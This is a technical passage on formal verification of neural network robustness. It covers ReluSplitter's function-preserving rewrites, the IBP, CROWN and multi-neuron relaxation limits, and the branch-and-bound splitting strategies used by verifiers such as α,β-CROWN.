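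Other rewrites, such as doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant and halving its outgoing weights, change neither the function nor the IBP and CROWN bounds. The intervals and lines scale with the neuron, and the halved outgoing weights cancel that scaling.

Li and Nguyen presented ReluSplitter at the software engineering conference ASE 2025, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*. The tool systematically rewrites existing benchmark networks to make them harder to verify without changing the functions they compute, so a property that held before still holds. Earlier generators retrained networks or trained new ones to imitate them, which can change the function and leave the right answer unknown.

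By default, the tool looks for neurons that are on throughout the region. Take such a neuron, with an input z that lies between l and u. ReluSplitter picks an offset τ between l and u and replaces the neuron with three others:

- a = ReLU(z − τ)
- b = ReLU(τ − z)
- merged output = ReLU(a − b + τ)

Both a and b are unstable, because z can be on either side of τ. If z is above τ, then a = z − τ and b = 0. If z is below τ, then a = 0 and b = τ − z. In both cases a − b = z − τ, so the merging neuron receives z, as the original neuron did. This also holds outside the perturbation region, so the two networks agree on every input.

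The merging neurons need an extra layer, which all the splits in one layer can share. Neurons that the tool does not split pass through that layer unchanged. In a convolutional layer, many neurons share one filter and must also share one offset, so the tool looks for the offset that makes as many of them unstable as possible. ReluSplitter can also scale a and b and undo the scaling at the merging neuron. This does not change the function in exact arithmetic, but Li and Nguyen avoid scales that would cause large rounding errors on a computer.

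The worked example has inputs x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and a neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1). The neuron's input z lies between 3 and 7, so it is always on. With τ = 4.5, the input of a ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and the input of b from −2.5 to 1.5. The gadget therefore increases the number of unstable neurons in the small network from two to four, and the number of on/off patterns from 4 to 16. Half of these patterns are irrelevant, since a and b are never on together and are both off only when z is exactly 4.5. Otherwise, whether z is above τ determines which of the two is on, but a verifier that treats a and b separately does not use this fact.

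### What each relaxation loses

In the gadget, IBP bounds a between 0 and 2.5 and b between 0 and 1.5, so a − b + 4.5 lies between 3 and 7, as before. The same holds for any offset τ, because the lowest value is −(τ − l) + τ = l and the highest is (u − τ) + τ = u. Every later layer therefore receives the same intervals as in the original network, so ReluSplitter leaves the IBP bound on the margin unchanged.

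A linear relaxation does lose precision. It originally needed no approximation, because the neuron's output was simply z. Now it needs a lower line for a and an upper line for b:

a ≥ α(z − 4.5) and b ≤ 0.9375 − 0.375(z − 4.5).

Together they give

a − b + 4.5 ≥ 4.5 + (α + 0.375)(z − 4.5) − 0.9375.

With α = 0.625, the right-hand side is z − 0.9375, so the best lower line parallel to the original lies 0.9375 below it. Other slopes tilt the line, but every choice is still 0.9375 too low at z = 4.5. For a general offset τ, this distance is (τ − l)(u − τ)/(u − l), which is largest when τ is halfway between l and u.

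The effect on a proof depends on what the rest of the network does with z. Suppose the margin is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5.

Both neurons are on for all these inputs, so the margin is 0.5 everywhere. If we split only the left neuron, the bounds change as follows.

| Method | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| CROWN, default slopes | 0.5 | −1 |
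| CROWN, best slopes | 0.5 | −0.4375 |
| Exact worst-case margin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the split, CROWN had two exact formulas in x₁ and x₂, which cancelled. After the split, one formula was only a bound, and its error was larger than the margin of 0.5. IBP never used the cancellation, so losing it did not weaken IBP's bound. If the true margin had been 2, CROWN would still have proved robustness with either choice of slopes. Adding unstable neurons can therefore prevent a proof when the margin is small, even if the same proof would succeed with a larger margin.

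### How much ReluSplitter slows verifiers

Li and Nguyen tested four complete verifiers (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou and nnenum) on problems from past verification competitions. α,β-CROWN combines CROWN's optimised slopes with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases, bounds each one and splits again where necessary. The networks included small ones for aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), fully connected digit classifiers (MNIST_FC), and two sets of CIFAR-10 image classifiers (Oval21 and SRI_ResNet).

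The researchers kept only problems that the verifiers could solve within 60 seconds for ACAS Xu or 120 seconds for the others. They then applied ReluSplitter to the first ReLU layer and tripled the time limit. The tool split the neurons that were always on in the fully connected networks and every filter in the convolutional ones.

The new network could take longer to certify simply because it is larger, so Li and Nguyen also built a baseline of the same size. For each split neuron, the baseline has two scaled copies, ReLU(sz) and ReLU((1 − s)z) for some s between 0 and 1. The copies sum to ReLU(z), and both are stable whenever the original neuron is. The baseline isolates the effect of size less well in convolutional networks, where some neurons in a filter may already be unstable. Both copies of such a neuron are also unstable, so the baseline adds instability as well as size.

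They ran each version five times and compared the median times. They defined slowdown as the new time divided by the original time, minus 1, so 0 means no change and 1 means the new version took twice as long.

| Networks | Verifier | Baseline, average | ReluSplitter, average | ReluSplitter, median | ReluSplitter, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
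| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 55.59 |
| MNIST_FC | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 | 148.78 |
| MNIST_FC | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 | 65.16 |
| MNIST_FC | nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.73 | 53.66 |
| Oval21 | α,β-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.87 | 25.16 |
| Oval21 | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.63 | 44.52 |
| SRI_ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 3.05 | 6.23 | 0.06 | 185.23 |
| SRI_ResNet | NeuralSAT | 0.07 | 3.94 | 0.88 | 78.40 |

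On MNIST_FC, α,β-CROWN took 12.61 times as long on average, but only 10% longer at the median. A minority of the 41 problems account for nearly all of the average increase. Li and Nguyen attribute this to the many trivial problems in their sample, where a verifier spends most of its time loading libraries and reading files. Verifiers tended to slow down more on the harder problems. The averages also understate the effect when a verifier timed out, because the true time is unknown. On the split MNIST_FC problems, Marabou timed out 13 times, α,β-CROWN three times, nnenum once and NeuralSAT never.

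Network size explains little of the slowdown on MNIST_FC, where the baseline made α,β-CROWN only 7% slower on average. It may explain more on SRI_ResNet, where α,β-CROWN timed out on some baseline networks even though it quickly solved both the original and the ReluSplitter versions. A verifier's speed can evidently depend on structural details that have little to do with the number of unstable neurons.

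α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT had timed out on 55 of the split problems across Oval21 and SRI_ResNet. Li and Nguyen reran them with a 20-minute limit, ten times the original, and only 7 were solved. No verifier gave contradictory answers on different versions of a problem, as expected if the versions compute the same function.

The competition used ReluSplitter networks in 2025, as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes, and again in 2026. The 2026 set contained 120 problems, a mix of original and split versions. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and another branch-and-bound tool, Vibecheck, solved all of them. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases. It found counterexamples to all 24 false properties but proved only 28 of the 96 true ones.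 Ladner and colleagues do not report results separately for the original and split problems, so it is unclear how many proofs SuperSimple lost because of the rewriting.

ReluSplitter is also an artificial test. The incoming weights of a and b are negative multiples of each other, so a verifier could search for such pairs and merge them back into one neuron. Li and Nguyen's results show that the same function can be much harder for today's verifiers in one form than in another, but they do not measure how much networks differ in this way after ordinary training.

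### Does an easily certified version always exist?

The rewritten two-neuron network raises the opposite possibility, that any robust network has an equivalent one that IBP can certify. Baader and colleagues prove that this is true if we allow a small error. Let f be any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs, and choose any tolerance δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network with the following property. For every box B in that set, if f ranges from l to u on B, the interval that IBP computes for the network

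- lies within l − δ to u + δ, and
- contains everything from l + δ to u − δ.

A box can be a single point, so the network's output is also within δ of f everywhere. The classical universal approximation theorem guarantees that a network this close to f exists, but not that it is easy to bound.

To apply the result to robustness, let f be the margin of a trained classifier. If the exact worst-case margin around an image is 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the IBP bound on the new network is at least 0.2, which proves that the new network is robust around that image. For a finite set of test images, we can choose δ smaller than the smallest positive worst-case margin. IBP then proves the new network robust on every image where a complete verifier could prove the old one robust. The same is true of any relaxation that is always at least as tight as IBP.

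The small error is sometimes unavoidable. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that single-neuron relaxations cannot exactly bound any finite ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) shows that relaxing a layer's neurons jointly removes this limitation.

### How the construction works

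Baader and colleagues cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. At each input, a slice's value is how far f rises through it, from 0 to δ/2. Adding the slices to the minimum of f gives f back. They then lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighboring grid points.

For each slice, the construction finds the boxes on the grid where f is above the slice's top. Each box gets a small network called a bump, which outputs 1 on the box and falls to 0 before the next grid points. The bumps for a slice may overlap, so the construction clips their sum s at 1 by computing 1 − ReLU(1 − s).

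Clipping keeps the IBP error small. Consider a region where f is well above a given slice. One of the slice's bumps equals 1 throughout the region, and IBP computes this exactly. The other bumps may have loose intervals, but these never go below 0, so the total is at least 1 and the clip returns 1. If f is well below the slice, every bump returns 0. If f passes through the slice within the region, the slice's true output can vary. IBP therefore makes errors only in a few slices near f's lowest and highest values in the region, and each error is at most the height of a slice.

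Their example is f(x) = 3x − x³ for x between −2 and 2, with five slices and δ = 1.6. For x between −1 and 1, f ranges from −2 to 2, while IBP bounds the network between −2 and 1.2. This range can be narrower than f's because the network only approximates f. The bounds are sound for the network, as a certificate for it requires.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to many other activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh. The method takes a function that rises from one level to another and stretches it until it resembles a step. For ReLU networks, this function is ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), which matches the expression in the rewritten margin above after a shift of 0.5.

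### Why existence is not enough

These constructions are far too large for images because, as Wang and colleagues point out, they grow exponentially with the size of the input domain. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, a grid with only two cells per pixel would have 2^784 cells, or about 10^236. Wang and colleagues' construction uses 4m + 2 ReLU neurons for a bump with m inputs, compared with 10m − 3 in Baader and colleagues' construction. This reduces the neurons for one MNIST bump from 7,837 to 3,138, but the main obstacle is the number of bumps. The theorem leaves open whether much smaller networks could have the same property.

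The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find such a network. Baader and colleagues construct their network directly from f, without training, and leave open how large it must be and how hard it is to find by standard optimisation. They conclude that if training fails to produce an accurate network that IBP can certify, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser did not find the right weights. This assumes that an accurate and robust function exists for the task. The theorem takes f as given and does not cover learning it from a limited number of examples.

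Wang and colleagues also show that converting a network is hard in general, even when we already have a robust one. They consider a network with inputs and output between 0 and 1 and ask for its lowest and highest outputs to within δ. This problem is NP-hard for any δ below ½, while for larger δ and for ½ itself, answering ½ for both outputs is always acceptable. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network whose highest output is above ½ + δ if the formula has a solution and at most ½ − δ if it does not, so any estimate of the highest output to within δ is enough to tell whether a solution exists.

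Unless P equals NP, no fast method can convert every network into one with nearly exact IBP bounds. With such a method, we could convert a network, run IBP once and read off its approximate range, but approximating that range is NP-hard. Like the hardness of exact verification, this is a worst-case result. A particular classifier may still have a compact, easily certified version, and a training method that looks for one directly does not have to convert every network.

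## Would a tighter bound remove the need for splitting?

A tighter bound can prove robustness where a looser one is inconclusive, so on some images it removes the need to split the problem into cases. But deciding the sign of the exact worst-case margin is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time bound can settle the question for every network and image. The remaining question is how much of the relaxation gap a tighter bound closes and how much computation it takes.

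### The convex relaxation barrier

In 2019, Salman and colleagues put most of the fast verifiers of the time into one framework. The methods differ only in how they treat the nonlinear functions. For a neuron with input z and output a = σ(z), a verifier chooses a convex function below σ and a concave function above it, and requires only that

lower(z) ≤ a ≤ upper(z).

Minimising the margin under these conditions is a convex problem. Fast-Lin and CROWN each use a particular choice of the two functions and a quick way to bound the minimum without solving the problem fully. For a ReLU, the tightest choice is the triangle. So no method in the framework can give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation does when every neuron's input bounds l and u are also the tightest the framework allows. This limit is called the convex relaxation barrier.

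Some verifiers solved a dual problem instead. They kept the ReLUs exact, added a penalty for any mismatch between one layer's output and the next layer's input, and searched for the penalty multipliers that gave the highest lower bound. Salman and colleagues proved that the best multipliers give exactly the same bound as the triangle, even though this method relaxes no ReLU. The equivalent result holds for most other common activation functions.

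The barrier also limits α-CROWN, which cannot beat a linear program that uses the best values of l and u for every neuron.

Finding those values takes a lot of computation because each hidden neuron requires two linear programs, one for l and one for u. Salman and colleagues did this on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, and their experiments used more than 22 years of processor time. They compared the result with a fast dual bound, PGD attacks and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). MILP gives each unstable neuron an on/off variable, so it finds the exact answer if it finishes, which here meant within a time limit of one hour.

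The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attack column gives the share of test images that the network misclassifies, with or without a PGD attack. The last two columns give the share that each method fails to prove robust. The MILP result is a range where the solver ran out of time on some images.

| Training | ε | PGD attack | MILP | Best single-neuron relaxation | Fast dual bound |
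|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On PGD examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With the dual bound in the loss | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| With the dual bound in the loss | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

In the first row, moving from the fast bound to the best relaxation proved another 8.7% of the images robust. MILP proved that at least another 12.9% were robust, but no method in the framework could prove this. In the third row this share was at least 27%. The barrier mattered much less for the networks trained with the dual bound, where the best relaxation came within 3 percentage points of the exact answer.

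Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest ε that each method could certify, on ten images per dataset. For MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, the attack's estimate of the largest safe ε was 1.5 to 5 times the certified value. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times.

The barrier still holds for methods inside the framework, but these measurements do not cover later verifiers, which work outside it. Salman and colleagues suggested some ways around the barrier, including branch and bound on unstable neurons and constraints that link neurons in the same layer. Branch and bound has since become the most effective complete approach, according to *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*.

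### What IBP cannot bound exactly

The 2019 experiment tested particular trained networks, so it leaves open whether another network computing the same function would have given exact bounds. The approximation theorem in the previous section allows an error δ. If no error is allowed, the answer depends on the relaxation.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a limit for IBP using three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 belong to class B, and the point 0 belongs to class A. A positive output means A and a negative output means B. The regions of radius ε around the points do not overlap as long as ε is below 1. The function 1 − |x| classifies all of them correctly, and a network can compute it as

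1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For inputs within ε of 0, IBP bounds each ReLU between 0 and ε, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 2ε. This bound cannot certify anything once ε reaches 0.5. The triangle relaxation instead bounds the two ReLUs above by the lines (x + ε)/2 and (−x + ε)/2. The x terms cancel when the lines are added, so the lower bound is 1 − ε, which is the exact minimum.

Mirman and colleagues show that IBP cannot match this with any ReLU network. If a network is right at every radius below 1, its output must be positive just inside x = 1 and negative just outside, so it is zero at 1 and, by the same reasoning, at −1. Their main theorem is that when a network has the same output at several inputs, IBP's range for some box strictly inside the one those inputs span already includes that output. Here, IBP's range must include zero for some region of radius less than 1, so IBP's proof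 fails there.

The theorem requires one network to work for every radius up to 1. If we stop at 0.9, five hidden neurons are enough:

s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 5 ReLU(x + 1.1))

output = 2 ReLU(s(x) + s(−x) − 1) − 1.

IBP computes an output of exactly 1 throughout the region around 0 and exactly −1 throughout the other two. The theorem of Mirman and colleagues applies only when regions with different labels come arbitrarily close to each other, so it cannot alone explain the low certified accuracy of the time, though they present it as an explanation. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then about 60%, while ordinary accuracy was above 95%.

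Their second theorem allows gaps but restricts the network to one hidden layer. The points are at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For any radius α between 0 and 1, IBP cannot prove all the regions robust for any such network once there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is nine points when α = 0.5. A one-hidden-layer network that is robust at all the points exists, so the obstacle is how IBP handles neurons in parallel. The five-neuron network above avoids this obstacle by placing neurons in successive layers, as the rewritten two-neuron network did.

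### What tighter relaxations can bound exactly

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* compares the relaxations by a strict standard: a relaxation is precise for a network if it computes the exact lowest and highest outputs on every box of inputs. A function passes for a relaxation if at least one finite ReLU network computes the function and the relaxation is precise for that network. The table covers continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces.

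| Function | IBP | Linear relaxation, fixed lower slope of 0 or 1 | Triangle | All neurons in a layer jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, never decreasing or never increasing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One input, convex or concave | Not always | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One input, any shape | Not always | Open | Open | Yes |
| The larger of two inputs | No | No | No | Yes |

Both linear relaxations can be precise for the same functions of one input, but the triangle depends less on how we write the network. For example, we can write |x| for x between −1 and 1 as −x + 2 ReLU(x). With a lower slope of 0, the lower bound is −x, which falls to −1. The triangle also includes the lower line ReLU(x) ≥ x, and together the two lines give the exact minimum of 0. For a convex function with k bends, a standard one-layer form allows 2^k networks, since each ReLU can open to the left or the right.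 The triangle is precise for all of them. With a fixed slope of 0, only one network of a similar form gives a precise result.

In the last row, max(x, y) is easy to bound without a relaxation. It never decreases when either input increases, so its minimum and maximum on a box are at the lowest and highest corners. The obvious network computes it as y + ReLU(x − y). For inputs between 0 and 1, the neuron's input z = x − y lies between −1 and 1, and the triangle's upper line is (z + 1)/2. This gives the upper bound (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1.

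Every other finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) also has this error on some box. The proof uses a region around a point on the diagonal x = y, small enough that each neuron stays on, stays off or switches exactly on the diagonal. In that region, a single ReLU of x − y plus a linear term can replace the whole network without loosening the triangle's bounds. The only such replacement that computes max(x, y) is the obvious network, which is imprecise.

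This theorem, too, rules out only a network whose bounds are exact on every box, so a useful proof in a particular region is still possible. For example, the network 1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y)) also computes max(x, y) when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The outer ReLU clips the output at 1, so the triangle relaxation gives the exact range over that whole square. On the smaller square from 0 to 0.5, the clipping has no effect, and the upper bound is 0.75 instead of 0.5.

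### Using a neuron's separate inputs

The triangle fails on max(x, y) because it bounds the ReLU's output using only the difference x − y. That difference is 0 at both x = y = 1 and x = y = 0.5, so the triangle allows the ReLU to output 0.5 at both points.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) takes the convex hull of the neuron's output and all its separate inputs. For ReLU(x − y) on the unit square, this gives two upper bounds, x and 1 − y. The second makes y + ReLU(x − y) at most 1, which is exact. The paper still calls this a single-neuron relaxation, but neither Salman and colleagues' framework nor the impossibility theorem covers it, because both assume that the relaxation uses only z.

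The number of upper bounds needed for a neuron with d inputs can be as high as ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ of the inputs, which is about 5 × 10^30 for d = 100. A verifier does not have to list them all. Given a candidate solution, it can find the bound that the solution violates most in time proportional to d, add it and solve again.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this idea. OptC2V adds the inequalities to the triangle's linear program in three rounds. FastC2V starts from DeepPoly, a method mathematically identical to CROWN, and replaces the upper bound at each neuron where it finds a better one. They tested the first 1,000 images of each test set, excluding misclassified ones. The table gives the number of images proved robust and, in brackets, the average seconds per image.

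| Method | MNIST, 6×100 | MNIST, 9×200 | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7) | 259 (5.6) | 359 (2.8) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7) | 392 (57.2) | 390 (15.3) |
| Triangle, linear program | 201 (50.5) | 307 (2,824.7) | 373 (38.1) |
| OptC2V | 429 (136.7) | 528 (3,450.7) | 398 (104.8) |
| Images that survived attack | 842 | 911 | 482 |

The names of the MNIST networks give layers × neurons per layer, and the values of ε were 0.026, 0.015 and 2/255. On the 9×200 network, FastC2V proved more images robust than the triangle's linear program did, in about a fiftieth of the time, so the barrier did not limit speed or precision there. But even OptC2V, after nearly an hour of computation per image, left 383 images neither proved robust nor successfully attacked, and some of them may not be robust.

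### Bounding several neurons jointly

A verifier can also take the convex hull of several neurons' outputs together. In the two-neuron example, p = ReLU(x + 0.5), q = ReLU(x − 0.5) and the margin is 0.1 + p − q. As x goes from −1 to 1, the triple (x, p, q) follows a path with corners at

(−1, 0, 0), (−0.5, 0, 0), (0.5, 1, 0) and (1, 1.5, 0.5).

The convex hull of this path is a tetrahedron, which four inequalities describe:

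- q ≥ 0
- p ≥ x + 0.5
- p ≤ (2x + 2 + q)/3
- q ≤ p/3

The triangle relaxation has nothing like the last one, which ties the two neurons together. It excludes the combination p = 0 and q = 0.125 that gave the triangle's bound of −0.025. Substituting it into the margin gives

0.1 + p − q ≥ 0.1 + 2p/3 ≥ 0.1,

so the joint relaxation proves the exact worst-case margin without splitting.

For any network with one hidden layer, the same method is exact if it covers all the neurons in that layer, because the margin is a linear function of the hidden outputs.

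### Why joint bounds are still incomplete

With a second hidden layer this argument breaks down. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* studies the tightest possible relaxation that works layer by layer, taking the convex hull of all of a layer's inputs and outputs at once. Here is a small example adapted from its proof. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the first layer compute

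a = ReLU(x + 1) and b = ReLU(x).

The second layer uses two ReLUs for each absolute value in

m(x) = |a − 1| + |b − 0.5| − 0.25.

The exact worst-case margin is 0.25. At x = −1 the first layer outputs (0, 0), and at x = 1 it outputs (2, 1). Any convex set containing both points also contains their average, (1, 0.5), which no input produces. Both absolute values are zero there, so the lower bound is −0.25 and the outcome is inconclusive. The average lowers the bound because the next layer is nonlinear and has its lowest value at that point. In a one-layer network, the average would be harmless because its margin would be the average of two real margins.

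The second layer's constraints cannot remove this point because they must hold for every input that the first layer's relaxation allows, including those the first layer cannot produce. Multiplying the margin by a large constant makes the gap as large as we like, so the theorem holds. For any input region with more than one point and any size of error, some ReLU network has a gap at least that large.

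A relaxation that covers several layers at once is still incomplete, even if it takes the exact convex hull of any run of consecutive layers up to 99% of the network's depth. We can insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged between the two halves of a bad example, until no run is long enough to link them. The theorem covers every fixed fraction below 100%. At 100% the relaxation is exact, but computing it is at least as hard as the original problem. These relaxations are also incomplete for smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh.

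### What rewriting the network changes

The example has a much simpler equivalent. For x between −1 and 1, the same margin is

m(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(−x) + 2 ReLU(x − 0.5).

Neither ReLU can be negative, so even IBP, which takes the least compute of these bounds, gets the exact minimum of 0.25 on this version of the function. A joint relaxation of whole layers fails on another version of the same function.

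The paper proves that for any ReLU network and any convex input region with flat sides, such as a box, there is a second network that gives the same outputs throughout the region. The layer-by-layer joint relaxation bounds this second network's lowest and highest outputs exactly. The construction adds a polynomial number of neurons that carry information about the input through to the last layer, so the relaxation can link the final values to the inputs that produced them.

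Such a network must exist for a single region, because we can replace the margin m with M + ReLU(m − M), where M is the exact worst-case margin. This changes nothing in the region, and any relaxation that keeps a ReLU's output at or above zero, including IBP, then gives a lower bound of at least M. But building this network requires knowing M, which is what we wanted to compute.

So exactness in one chosen region does not distinguish joint relaxations from single-neuron ones. The paper's claim that single-neuron relaxations cannot match its result depends on the stricter requirement that one network be exact on every box. The function max(x, y) distinguishes the two under that requirement, because a relaxation that uses x and y separately is exact for y + ReLU(x − y) on every box.

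The theorem also does not give a fast verifier. The rewritten network has a modest number of extra neurons, but describing the convex hull of a whole layer can take exponentially many inequalities, and computing it may be intractable, according to the paper.

### Joint bounds in practice

Practical verifiers therefore use joint bounds selectively. kPoly, an early method, bounds small groups of neurons jointly. On the networks in the table above, it certified 441, 506 and 399 images, close to OptC2V's results, and its average time ranged from 40 seconds to 8 minutes per image. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, since kPoly links neurons within a layer and theirs links each neuron to its individual inputs.

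Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, generate joint bounds for only a few neurons. Their method first computes single-neuron bounds. It then picks neurons with the same rules that verifiers use to decide where to split, on the grounds that these rules already find neurons whose relaxation is too loose. It adds joint inequalities for those neurons, uses them to tighten the other bounds, and repeats. The final bounds are never looser than the initial single-neuron bounds.

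Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, a complete verifier, and tested it on fully connected MNIST networks. The new version solved 49% more problems than the original and took 17% less time. They compared it only with other bounding methods inside Marabou, so the figures do not show how it compares with α,β-CROWN. Marabou still splits the problem when the tighter bounds are inconclusive.

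## How does splitting turn an inconclusive bound into a proof?

A bound that is too loose over a whole region can be tight enough over each part of it. On a smaller region, the neurons' ranges are narrower, so fewer neurons are unstable and the lines around those that remain unstable fit more closely. Branch and bound divides any region that a single bound cannot settle and bounds the parts separately.

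### The loop

Starting with the whole perturbation region, a verifier repeats three steps:

1. Compute a certified lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, this region is proved.
2. If not, search the region for a counterexample. If the search finds one, stop, because the classifier is not robust.
3. If neither step gives an answer, split the region into two parts that together cover it, and go back to step 1 with each part.

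The proof is complete when every part has been proved. The certified lower bound for the original region is then the lowest of the bounds on the parts. If time runs out first, the outcome is inconclusive.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the α,β-CROWN verifier runs this loop. The verifier can bound tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. It also repeats the search for counterexamples on each part, since they may be easier to find in a smaller region.

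### Finishing the two-neuron example

In the two-neuron example, the margin is 0.1 + p − q, with p = ReLU(x + 0.5), q = ReLU(x − 0.5) and x between −1 and 1. IBP gave a lower bound of −0.4, although the exact minimum is 0.1. Splitting the range at x = 0 lets IBP prove robustness.

| Range of x | Input of p's neuron | Input of q's neuron | IBP bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5, unstable | −1.5 to 0.5, unstable | −0.4 |
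| −1 to 0 | −0.5 to 0.5, unstable | −1.5 to −0.5, off | 0.1 + 0 − 0 = 0.1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5, on | −0.5 to 0.5, unstable | 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.1 |

The bound of −0.4 came from combining p = 0 with q = 0.5. This combination is impossible in the left half, where q is always 0, and in the right half, where p is at least 0.5. One neuron is still unstable in each half, so a proof does not require every neuron to be stable.

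Whether a split gives a proof depends on the position of the cut and the bounding method. With IBP, any cut between −0.1 and 0.6 gives a proof, but a cut at −0.5 gives a bound of −0.4 on the right-hand part. CROWN with its default slopes still gives a bound of −0.4 on the left half, because its lower line for p is x + 0.5. It needs another cut at −0.5, after which both neurons are stable in each of the two new parts.

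### What it costs to split the input

Suppose the relaxation gap on a box is at most C times the length of the box's longest side. IBP satisfies this for some constant C, because each layer can stretch an interval by at most a fixed factor. The factors multiply from layer to layer, so C can be very large in a deep network.

Let m be the exact worst-case margin, and assume it is positive. Every box inside the region has an exact minimum of at least m, so its certified lower bound is at least m − C × (longest side). This is positive once every side is shorter than m/C. If each of d inputs has a range of w, we need about Cw/m pieces per input, and the total number of boxes is on the order of

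(Cw/m)^d.

Halving the margin therefore multiplies the number of boxes by 2^d, and each additional input multiplies it by Cw/m. The formula is for a uniform grid. Branch and bound often needs far fewer boxes because it stops splitting a box once its bound is positive. In the two-neuron example, C = 1 works for IBP, so the formula gives 2/0.1 = 20 boxes, but two were enough.

Whether this approach is practical usually depends on the number of inputs. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance have five inputs. Cutting each range into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, which a graphics processor can bound in a few batches. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs, and cutting each range in two would give more than 10^924 boxes.

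Results from the 2026 verification competition, which Ladner and colleagues report, fit this pattern. An entrant called Agate combined IBP with input splitting, while SuperSimple used tighter bounds without splitting. The table shows how many properties each tool proved.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Agate | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 85 | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 30 | 162 | 161 | 418 |
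| CORA (image classifiers) | 784 or 3,072 | 0 | 21 | 25 |
| MalBeWare (malware classifiers) | about 4,000 | 0 | 120 | 121 |

Splitting more than made up for Agate's looser bounds with five inputs, but it produced no proofs with hundreds or thousands. Agate was an early version with a bug that invalidated its counterexamples, so its totals may also reflect an unfinished tool.

A verifier can save work by choosing carefully which input to split. The simplest rule is to halve the longest side. Li and colleagues usually prefer to use the linear bound A₁x₁ + A₂x₂ + … + k and split the input with the largest |A_i| × (side length). That product is how much the bound changes across input i's range.

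Some properties cannot be proved by this kind of cutting. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives the example of a network that computes max(x, y) as x + ReLU(y − x), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1. The output reaches 1, so the property holds with zero margin, and the formula above gives no finite number of boxes. In a square of side h at the corner x = y = 1, the linear upper bound is (x + y + h)/2, which reaches 1 + h/2, so the proof fails however small the square is.

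One slanted cut along the line y = x solves the problem. On one side the ReLU is off and the output is x, and on the other it is on and the output is y. Hjort and Rezine's tool makes such cuts along a neuron's linear bounds. On ACAS Xu it needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than ReluVal, an older tool that only halves input ranges.

### Splitting neurons instead

The slanted cut works because it fixes whether a neuron is on or off on each side. Most verifiers for large ReLU networks do this directly by picking an unstable neuron with input z and splitting the problem into two cases, z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0. In each case the neuron is stable, so it needs no relaxation.

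A network with k unstable neurons has at most 2^k cases, however small the margin is and however many pixels the image has. For most image classifiers, that is far too many to list, so the method relies on the bounds to prove most cases after a few splits.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) represent the process as a tree in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. The original problem is at the root, and each branch fixes one more neuron. If the bounds prove a case after three decisions, the verifier can skip all the cases below it.

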